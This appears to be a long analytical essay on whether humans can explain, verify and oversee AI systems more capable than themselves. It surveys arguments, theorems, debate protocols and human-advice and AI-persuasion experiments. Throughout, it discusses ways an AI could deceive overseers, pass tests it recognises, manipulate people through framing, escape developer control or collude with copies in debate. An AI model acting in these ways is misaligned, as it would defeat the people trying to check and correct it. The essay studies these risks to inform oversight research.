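Carlsmith also considers how anyone could judge what such a system does. An overseer may want a system to be honest but be unable to tell whether it is. The overseer could try to catch a lie by checking whether a statement is true, but the system may know far more about the subject. Catching it by looking inside the system requires working out what the system takes to be true.

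Carlsmith thinks that evaluating a system stronger than any human probably requires *scalable oversight*, a set of methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. These methods use other AI systems to make evaluations that people could not make alone. Telling whether a system is lying may therefore take superhuman ability that people would have to get from machines. Carlsmith is unsure how much such help can achieve, and asks whether a giant team of average workers from an online task marketplace could learn to evaluate research in string theory.

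People might be unable to expose an AI's lies even if every lie had a simple explanation. A false statement about a drug's side effects, for example, would be easy to understand once exposed, but there may be nobody who can expose it.

Another argument applies the idea of *computational irreducibility* to AI. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is not, because astronomers can work out the Earth's position far in the future without simulating every moment in between. Many ecosystems seem to be irreducible, and a very capable AI system acting in the world might be too. In that case, even researchers with full access to its internals could not predict its behaviour more efficiently than by running it in the same surroundings.

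The argument allows for predictions that ignore detail, such as those made with the equations of fluid dynamics. Biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females without being able to say which animals will breed. "This system misleads its overseers whenever it gains by doing so" might be a general fact of the same kind. If so, irreducibility would not stop anyone from discovering it, but nobody has shown whether it is. Overseers also can't rely on running the system to find out. As Carlsmith points out, they cannot safely test whether it would take a real opportunity to seize control, because they might not get a second try if it did.

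In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer considers options that people could not conceive of. No human can give an example of one, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer suggests that a superintelligent system might leave people in the same position, unable ever to know "what hit us".

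He considers the reply that humans have language and culture, and so could eventually learn anything important. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and mentions quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. The example supports him less than he suggests, because physicists understand quantum theory well enough to calculate with it, teach it and design lasers with it. It would be more worrying if there were important facts that people could not state at all, as the ants cannot state any fact about the farms.

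### Deception and manipulation

Deception requires someone to hold a false belief, and if that person is human, the belief has to be something a human can think. Suppose the drug-design system leads its overseers to believe that an unsafe molecule is safe. It may have done this through thousands of small choices about which data to show to whom, too many for anyone to follow, but the overseers' false belief is still easy to describe.

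People do not know which of their beliefs are false. Even when they discover that a system has given them a false belief, it may have made an honest mistake. It deceived them only if it caused the belief because the belief serves its objective. If no human can understand that objective, people might establish that a system had misinformed them a hundred times and still be unable to say why. Statistics could help somewhat. If the errors nearly always help to keep the system running, or disappear whenever someone is about to check, they are unlikely to be accidental.

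On this definition, nobody deceived the ants about the anteater farms, because the ants had no beliefs about farms and so no false ones. An AI system could likewise harm people without deceiving them if its actions lay entirely outside human concepts.

People can describe the effects of manipulation, such as a patient agreeing to join a drug trial after talking to an AI system, and experimenters can measure them by comparing people who talked to the system with people who did not. But good advice could have led the patient to the same choice. To call it manipulation, someone has to know that the system bypassed or exploited her judgement. That depends on how the system influenced her, which people may be unable to understand.

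Overseers could suspect that a system had manipulated someone, without knowing how, if the reasons she heard did not seem enough to account for her change of mind. A reason can persuade her through her own judgement only if she can grasp it. If the system changed her mind by a method no human could follow, something other than the reasons she heard must have caused at least part of the change.

A system would be harder to catch if it gave only true and relevant reasons but chose their order, timing and wording using a detailed model of the patient. An overseer could check every sentence of the conversation and find nothing wrong. Yampolskiy expects that advanced systems could tailor their explanations to a particular person's mental capacity and exploit its limits. An overseer reading the transcript has many of the same limits as the patient.

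### Agency

With deception, at least the false belief has to be one that a human can understand. Agency has no similar requirement, because its definition does not mention people, and an agent's goal could involve something for which people have no concept.

People can recognise agency without knowing the goal. If a system keeps finding new routes to a result as engineers block the old ones, the engineers have good evidence that it is pursuing something. People can also recognise many actions that would harm them. Carlsmith's examples include sabotage, a system copying itself out of its developer's control, directly harming people and trying to take over the world. He expects most reasonable instructions to rule these out clearly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that the concepts behind a system's motives need not be especially human, as long as the motives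 lead it to reject such options.

If Carlsmith is right, overseers need to explain much less. They would have to know that the system will not do certain things they can name, but not what its ultimate goal is. However, people can only name what they can conceive of. Ants who could write rules for humans might have banned killing ants, but they could not have banned anteater farms. A broader rule against causing ants to die would cover the farms if humans obeyed it, but the ants could not tell whether a particular activity broke the rule.

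### What people can know without following the method

A beginner playing a strong chess engine can predict that the engine will win, though not which moves it will make, only because the beginner knows it is trying to win. So people can predict the outcome of a system's behaviour without being able to follow its methods, provided they know its goal. With a general-purpose system, the goal may be exactly what overseers are trying to find out. If they knew that a system far more capable than themselves was trying to deceive them, they could predict by the same reasoning that it would probably succeed. That would be a good reason not to release it, but it would not help them work out which of its statements are false.

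The philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to illustrate what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what best serves those desires given those beliefs. People can also try to predict a machine's behaviour from the physics of its parts, or from what each part was designed to do. For a chess computer, the intentional stance is far easier than tracing the circuits. The behaviour of a very capable AI system might similarly make sense in terms of the desires people attribute to it, even if nobody can follow its workings.

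Carlsmith describes how researchers could gather evidence for descriptions of this kind. People learn about one another mainly from behaviour. Carlsmith is confident, for example, that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one. Researchers can study an AI system much more thoroughly than people can study one another, by testing it on a huge range of inputs and repeating the tests after each change to its training. Carlsmith thinks this could lead to a rigorous psychology of AI systems, with its own versions of categories such as "integrity" and "narcissism". He thinks it may not be that hard to reach a point where people trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world.

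The intentional stance is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand the agency of a very capable system, but it works less well for deception. It gives a clear description of an honest system and of one that only pretends to be honest, but tests cannot tell them apart if the pretender recognises the tests. Carlsmith himself says that studying behaviour is not enough to identify systems that are good at pretending. The stance also needs a goal that people can state, such as winning, because "it wants something we have no word for" predicts very little.

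People can invent new words, however. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new vocabulary to understand AI. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim similarly says that people have to expand what they know to understand machines and communicate with them.

New concepts can shorten a long explanation. Someone who has learned about regression to the mean needs only a sentence to understand why hospitals with unusually bad results one year tend to do better the next, even if nobody changes anything. Chess grandmasters have learned concepts from a superhuman program, so people can learn at least some machine concepts.

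The vocabulary proposal shows that people can go beyond the words they have now, but not that they could learn every concept. Some concepts might require more working memory than anyone has, or depend on so many others that learning them would take several lifetimes. Learning a concept from the system that people are trying to understand is also risky, since a deceptive system could teach it misleadingly. People would need to check what they had learned, for instance by using it to predict what the system does in new cases.

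A more general objection is that such arguments would also rule out things people already do. Yampolskiy notes that people are black boxes too, yet they catch one another lying every day. They do so without a complete account of the liar's brain. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, but engineers have verified some large and important ones. A neural network whose deception no inspection could uncover may be possible in principle. But training produces only a small and special subset of all possible networks, and there is no particular reason to expect their deception to be as well hidden as is mathematically possible.

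Researchers may be able to detect deception in a model without understanding all of its computation, much as engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the crystals in its steel are arranged. The crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale properties, such as stiffness and strength, and deception may likewise be a large-scale feature of what a model does. Nobody has established that very capable models are organised this way, and a model, unlike steel, might change its internal workings to pass an inspection. The possibility is still enough to counter the claim that understanding *must* fail, though very capable systems could arrive before researchers have tools good enough to inspect them.

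### Drop the requirement or do not build the system

If the argument from human limits is right about some future system, no human could follow an adequate explanation of what it is pursuing or whether it deceives people. Sceptics of explainability could then argue that regulators should drop the requirement because it cannot be met. Others could argue that people must understand a system before they use it, so nobody should build this one.

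In his paper, Yampolskiy writes that it is essential for safety that people understand what AI systems are doing and why. But he also says that people should discourage limiting a system to decisions it knows it can explain, because the worse decisions that result may be unsafe too. If he is right that some of a superintelligent system's decisions are impossible to explain, it is hard to see how anyone could use such a system safely.

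The impossibility of explaining an AI system does not by itself favour either side of the debate over whether explainability is necessary. If nobody can inspect a bridge, fining the owner for not inspecting it is pointless, but that is no reason to drive across. Engineers could still test the bridge by sending heavily loaded lorries over it first. Sceptics of explainability must likewise argue that overseers can get enough assurance without an explanation, from the system's record, from verification or from other machines.

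That premise is hard to defend for sceptics who rely on the argument from human limits. The same argument implies that the system could deceive people in ways nobody can follow, so its good record would be weak evidence.

People who conclude that nobody should build the system must show that no other kind of assurance would be enough, and that doing without the system is feasible and better than taking the risk. Conitzer's stories illustrate the harm this caution could do. In one, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond the ants' understanding, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that even this restriction might not be safe, since the humans could steer ants towards anteaters to kill the anteaters at the last moment.

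A ban on unexplainable AI systems might deprive people of cures for diseases. It would also have to be hard to evade, or the least cautious developers would be the ones building such systems.

Developers could instead build systems that are easier to follow. Carlsmith discusses building a capable agent from several AI components that communicate in language people can read. He compares this to a company, whose plans are easier to follow than an employee's brain because its staff write them down in memos. The written reasoning would have to reflect what drives the system's behaviour. He expects such systems would eventually be slower or more expensive to build than systems whose reasoning need not be readable, and is unsure whether this approach could produce superintelligence. He still thinks it might be worth these drawbacks, at least some of the time.

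Overseers may also face dangerous systems to which the argument from human limits does not apply. Conitzer describes AI that is vastly better than people in some respects, such as speed or engineering skill, but understands the world less well in others. He thinks people may have to deal with this kind of AI before they can create superintelligence. Such a system might quickly design and release a lethal organism. People might be able to understand what it was doing, but not in time to stop it.

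## Mathematical results on explaining a system and on checking it

Yampolskiy's claim that no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible now has a mathematical counterpart. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that these four conditions cannot all hold:

- The system works in a complex environment, where the right outputs are complicated even for someone who has the inputs.
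- The system performs well.
- People can understand the explanation of its behaviour.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

In most applications, nobody can simplify the environment, and nobody wants a worse system or an unreadable explanation. Suzuki and Wang therefore recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

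"Understandable" is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses length instead. A short explanation may still be gibberish, but nobody can understand one that is too long to read. So if no short explanation is completely faithful, no understandable one is either.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to its full length. Switching programming languages changes these figures by at most a fixed amount. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) had already used this measure to study how far people can explain AI systems. Suzuki and Wang use a version in which the program is given the input, which doesn't count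 toward the program's length.

*Log-perplexity* measures how improbable an output is under a model. An output with a probability of 1 in 2 has a log-perplexity of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. A model that performs well assigns high probabilities to the right outputs, so its log-perplexity on them is low.

The theorem relates the two quantities to the length of an explanation:

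$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L\,|e| + 2\log\big(L\,|e| + 1\big) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c$$

With logarithms to base 2, the symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the input, such as a question, and $y$ is an output, such as the answer.
- $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system responds to $x$ with $y$, so $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ is the log-perplexity.
- $e$ is a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to $x$, and $|e|$ is its length in characters.
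- $L$ is the largest number of bits that any character takes up. It is 7 for ASCII, a basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks.
- $C(y \mid x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $y$ for a program that already has $x$.
- $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

An explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can read it and calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

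To prove the inequality, Suzuki and Wang construct a program that prints the answer $y$. The program contains the explanation and uses it to calculate the system's probabilities. It uses a code that gives likely outputs short labels and unlikely ones long labels, so picking out $y$ takes roughly $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. This program cannot be shorter than the shortest program that prints $y$, which gives the inequality.

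Suppose a system writes a 5,000-character answer with a complexity of 30,000 bits, and its log-perplexity on that answer is 10,000 bits. With $L = 7$, and ignoring $c$, the inequality becomes:

$$7\,|e| + 2\log\big(7\,|e| + 1\big) \ \ge\ 20{,}000$$

A completely faithful explanation needs at least 2,854 characters, the shortest length that satisfies the inequality. Roughly speaking, the system has learned 20,000 bits of information about the answer that are not in the question, and the explanation has to contain them.

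These numbers favour the theorem. Ordinary compression programs shrink English prose by about half or more, so 30,000 bits is high for 5,000 characters. Ignoring $c$ also favours the theorem, because $c$ is negative. In the proof, it includes three times the length of the program that reads the explanation. If that program were one kilobyte long, or 8,000 bits, $c$ would cancel the 20,000 bits and the theorem would require nothing. The factor of three is larger than necessary, but a program with as much background knowledge as a human reader would be far longer than a kilobyte.

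### What the theorem leaves of the conclusion

For a single answer, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer itself. A program can print the answer by storing it and copying it out, so $C(y \mid x)$ exceeds the answer's length by at most a constant. A 5,000-character answer in ASCII takes up 35,000 bits, so even if the system were certain of that answer, with a log-perplexity of zero, the theorem would require an explanation of at most about 35,000 bits.

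Suzuki and Wang cite a reading speed of 238 words a minute, at 4.6 characters a word, to argue that people cannot read through a model's parameters. At that speed, a person can read 2,850 characters in less than three minutes and 5,000 in less than five. An explanation that people could follow might need to be much longer than the minimum, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Complete faithfulness in this sense may also be of little use. If a system always gives the same answer to a question, then simply stating that answer is a completely faithful explanation of how it responds. A chemist who wants to know why the system chose a particular molecule would learn more from an incomplete explanation, such as the earlier one about the shape of a binding site.

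Some complex outputs also have short explanations. A program that tosses a fair coin a million times produces complex results, but that description explains its behaviour completely. The log-perplexity is about as high as the complexity, so the inequality requires almost nothing of the explanation. The theorem matters when a system has learned something complicated that isn't just chance. Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of computing their measure of complexity in practice. They hypothesise that no short program could do what language models do, based on how poorly computers generated text before large models.

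Their conclusion is more convincing for an explanation of a whole system. The theorem also applies to 100,000 questions treated as one long input, with the answers as one long output. If the system has learned 20,000 bits about each answer, with no overlap, a completely faithful explanation needs about 286 million characters, which would take six months to read without stopping. In practice much of the information would overlap, but a large model has still learned a great deal. Its source code and parameters together are a completely faithful explanation. Even for a small model, seven billion parameters stored at 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits, or about 14 years of continuous reading.

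Suzuki and Wang also remark that the proof still works if the output includes the values of the system's internal states. This makes the output much longer, so the theorem can require a longer explanation. A language model with 32 layers, each holding 4,096 numbers for every four characters of text, would produce about 160 million internal numbers while writing 5,000 characters. A completely faithful explanation of even one answer could then be too long to read.

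However, it would have to account for every one of those numbers, which overseers rarely need. Adding internal states also changes what the theorem measures. The environment doesn't determine what the internal numbers should be, so $C(y \mid x)$ now depends on the system's complexity as well as on the task.

A law requiring a complete, readable account of everything a large model might do would probably be impossible to satisfy. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and their theorem does not rule out such narrower explanations. They leave measuring partial faithfulness and finding its limits to future work, so the theorem does not settle whether a short, accurate description could reveal that a system is misleading people.

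### Rice's theorem and particular programs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Ever printing a false statement is one such property. Overseers therefore cannot avoid the need for explanation by using a program that inspects every possible system and always judges its behaviour correctly.

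*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof. Applied to false statements, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program ever prints a false statement.
2. Take any program and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs the old one on that input, without printing anything, and prints a false statement if the old one finishes.
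3. The new program prints a false statement only if the old one finishes. The procedure could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the procedure in step 1 cannot exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a verifier meant to determine whether all of a model's outputs fit a given set of values. For any such verifier, someone could build a model on which it fails.

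Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program has a property. For example, a program that prints "2 + 2 = 4" and stops obviously never prints a false statement. A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know", and overseers could refuse to use any system that gets this answer. Developers could also design a system together with a proof of its safety. The theorem gives no reason to prefer explanation to other ways of checking, because it applies equally to any fixed procedure for explaining programs.

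A model with fixed limits on its inputs and outputs also avoids the problem in principle, because someone could test it on every possible input. In practice, inputs of 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, allow about $10^{4699}$ possibilities, which is far too many to test. Checking such a model therefore depends on whether there is a faster method.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists several discouraging results. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For one class of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, checking simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially.

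These results are about the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Engineers routinely use model checking, a method for verifying hardware and software designs, even though the same paper lists a common form of it as a hard problem too. But engineers can design a chip to be easy to check, while training does not usually make a neural network easy to check.

### Interactive proofs

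Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest prover must almost never convince it of a false one.

A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. For example, a ring of six dots differs from two separate triangles, even though both have six dots, six lines and two lines at every dot. Telling large graphs apart can be much harder. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs differ:

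1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of that graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to identify which graph the verifier chose.

If the graphs differ, the prover can always get this right. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no clue to which one the verifier chose, so the prover can only guess. A prover who cannot tell them apart survives 20 rounds with probability

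$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

The verifier can become almost certain that the graphs differ without ever learning what the difference is.

A track record relies on tests that resemble real use and on the prover behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. The graph proof relies on neither. As long as the verifier keeps the coin tosses secret, a false claim has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing, even if the prover knows it is being tested and has built up a perfect record in order to deceive the verifier this time.

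In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that *IP = PSPACE*. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient verifier can settle with an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

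For example, PSPACE includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in certain board games with a limited number of moves. Finding the answer might take longer than the age of the universe, but a prover who knew it could prove it to a verifier using an ordinary computer. The method turns the question into an equation about polynomials. A false claim then gives wrong values at nearly every point, so the verifier can detect it by checking a few random points.

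This result strongly supports sceptics of explainability, because it shows that a weak overseer can sometimes check a vastly more capable system without understanding it. But it applies only to questions that people can state exactly, and the prover may need an unrealistic amount of computing power.

### AI debate

Many questions about AI systems require human judgement and cannot be written as equations. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers to such questions and a human judge decide which has won.

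Suppose the two systems disagree about whether White can force a win from a chess position. A judge who plays badly could have them play the game out. If both play perfectly, the result shows who was right, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE. They called their complexity arguments "analogies only", because they did not expect trained models to be able to answer all such questions.

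The judge may need to examine very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called *cross-examination*. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, the other, Bob, points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with $2^{20}$ (about a million) simple steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the exact function they are arguing about.

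Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes pointed out in 2020 that this allows *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a huge number of plausible steps with an error hidden among them. The honest debater may be unable to find the error and show it to the judge.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, and the number of human judgements the verifier needs does not grow with the number of steps. However, it covers only a limited class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers a broader class, in which small errors in the supporting claims do not overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee holds only on average, so a debater might still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. This is a serious gap for overseers worried about deception,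 because those questions could be the ones that matter most.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for the same class of problems. In its main example, Alice has to show that most of the published papers on a subject support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob has no idea which claims are false, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have more than a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one.

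If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules, Alice therefore loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The paper Bob picks may be hard to judge, so Alice can break down her claim about it in the same way. Suppose she breaks down a claim three times in all, giving 99 supporting claims each time, and Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one each time. A single debate then exposes a false original claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times raises this minimum to 95% and requires 191 human judgements, compared with 970,299 to check every claim at the lowest level.

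Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that it can question the judge but cannot use any knowledge of how the judge answers. The proof of IP = PSPACE avoids this limit by using the exact formula behind the question. Li and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement, since they would essentially have to "read the code" that implements it. Only experiments can test whether real models and judges satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

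### Why honesty is hard to prove

Overseers would most like to check the claim "this system is not deceiving us". The proofs require a precise question, and it is hard to make this one precise. A formal version would need to specify:

- what the overseers believe, which may not be clear even to them
- whether the belief is false, which may be what they were using the system to find out
- what the system's objective is, although its developers may not know what objective training produced
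- whether the system caused the belief *because* it served that objective, which depends on what the system would have done otherwise.

One shortcut would be to define deception as saying something that the system's internal states represent as false. A verifier could in principle check for this, but only once interpretability researchers had worked out what the system represents as true, which would itself partly explain the system. This definition would also miss a system that misleads people by choosing which true statements to make.

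Debate allows less precise questions, because a person can decide whether a particular message is misleading. But the theorems treat the judge's verdict as the correct answer. If the message would fool the judge, a debate that follows every rule can still reach the wrong conclusion. The guarantees also assume that an honest debater will try to expose a dishonest one. If both debaters are copies of the system under suspicion, they might cooperate to hide its deception.

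"This system never deceives anyone" is also the kind of sensitive claim that Li and colleagues' method cannot check efficiently. One deceptive conversation in a million makes the claim false, and unless Bob knows which conversations to suspect, he may have to check them all. Checking that at least 99% of the conversations were honest would be easier, but would still allow up to 10,000 deceptive ones.

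Overseers could instead check the system's important statements one by one. If a statement comes with a proof that a simple program can check, as in machine-checked mathematics, it matters much less whether the system is trying to deceive, because a false statement would fail the check. The drug company could use this approach to confirm that a specified simulation gave the result its system reported. It could not confirm this way that the molecule is safe for patients, because nobody can express that as a formula, so it would still need a clinical trial.

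## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system

The theorems about debate assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, and the reliability argument assumes that people use good advice sensibly. Researchers can test both assumptions without waiting for a superhuman system. They choose a task they know the answers to, give it to an overseer who doesn't know them, and let the overseer rely on a system that is better at the task. The overseer can be a person or a smaller AI model.

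Experiments with overseers weaker than the system can measure oversight only on problems whose answers someone already knows. The systems that worry people most would work on problems nobody has solved, so applying the results to those systems requires a further inference.

### People advised by a more accurate system

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. According to Buijsman, each participant gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then reconsider. Correct answers earned extra money. Participants in the control group scored 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

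Buijsman's explanation is that people did not follow the system. Their reluctance explains why they fell so far short of 86%, but not why they gained nothing at all. A review either is deceptive or isn't, so whenever a participant and the system disagree, one of them is right. The system's lead in accuracy is therefore the share of reviews on which switching would help, minus the share on which it would hurt. Someone who switched in a random 28% of disagreements could expect to gain

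$$0.28 \times (86 - 55.5) \approx 8.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

and score about 64%. The participants seem to have been worse than random at choosing when to give way, unless the reviews they saw contained more than the usual share of the system's mistakes. Anyone who always copied an 86% accurate system would have scored about 86%, which is the sceptics' case for taking the person out of the loop.

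Telling people how accurate a system is helps only a little. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Feedback on the system's real performance had a slightly larger effect. Agreement settled at around 75% for a system that had been right 55% of the time, and at 85–90% for one that had made no mistakes. In a 2023 study, He and colleagues found no statistical difference in accuracy between people advised by better systems and people advised by worse ones, and the people always did worse than the system advising them.

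Experts have trouble too. In 2022, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. The most experienced recruiters made the opposite mistake. They were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, which helped when the system was mediocre but hurt when it was good, most of all when it was always right.

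These studies are several years old and used narrow systems, but they measured how people treat advice, which has presumably changed less than the systems have. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, from least to most demanding: taking over when a system fails, spotting its errors, and performing better together with it than either could alone. The hotel-review participants only needed to spot errors, and they did not manage it. Gaube and colleagues say that explainability "may" be a prerequisite for effective oversight, and this evidence justifies their caution.

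### What an explanation has to improve

An explanation might help people decide when to defer to the system, but this is hard to measure because people can score better without understanding more. Suppose an impressive but uninformative explanation leads the hotel-review participants to switch to the system's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 28%, still at random. Their expected score rises from 64% to about 74% because the system is usually right. An experimenter who looked only at scores would mistake their increased trust for better judgement.

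A useful explanation makes people both more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept mistakes. Overseers who suspect deception care mostly about the mistakes, because a deceptive system can give wrong advice selectively and support it with the most convincing reasons it can generate. A fair test of explanations therefore has to include misleading ones as well as sound ones.

Studies of how people use explanations in everyday work are discouraging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that its answer was accurate. Experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They used the plan, which is an explanation of future behaviour, as a substitute for checking. These are observations of people's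 habits, so they can't show how well the same people would have done without the plan.

The persuasion experiments come closer to testing misleading reasons, because the AI systems made both true and false claims and the researchers checked which were true.

### Persuasion by AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford.

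In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

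The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online survey panel to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
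|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel members | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

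The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It may have helped slightly, but the improvement of about one point could be due to chance. The last row compares results within a single experiment. Measured that way, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI systems.

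The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views shifted. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

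Researchers did not need to look inside any model to find a short explanation for a superhuman ability to persuade. This counts against the idea that a stronger system's influence on people must be beyond human understanding. However, it is only one case, and the researchers chose the method of persuasion by telling the AI systems to rely on information. A system left to find its own method might use one that is harder to describe.

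It is also unclear whether this was manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only this last explanation would clearly involve exploiting people's judgement, and the data cannot distinguish it from the others.

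### What the participants noticed

Nobody asked the participants directly what had changed their minds, but their responses to false claims suggest that they could not have said reliably. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. An AI system's reasons could therefore make people more confident without helping them tell truth from error, and a test of explanations should check for this failure. The researchers did not assign false claims at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide.

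The other result comes from the fourth experiment, in which participants talked with an AI system or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The researchers had told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants afterwards rated how far their partner had used each of seven strategies, and they rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven. The biggest differences were on helping them form a definite plan to give and on building up from small commitments to larger ones. Both were larger than the difference on the strategy the AI had been told to use. The AI may have used some of the other strategies as well. But higher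 ratings on all seven seem more likely to reflect a general sense of having been convinced, as Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest. If so, an overseer could learn little about a system's methods by interviewing the people it had influenced.

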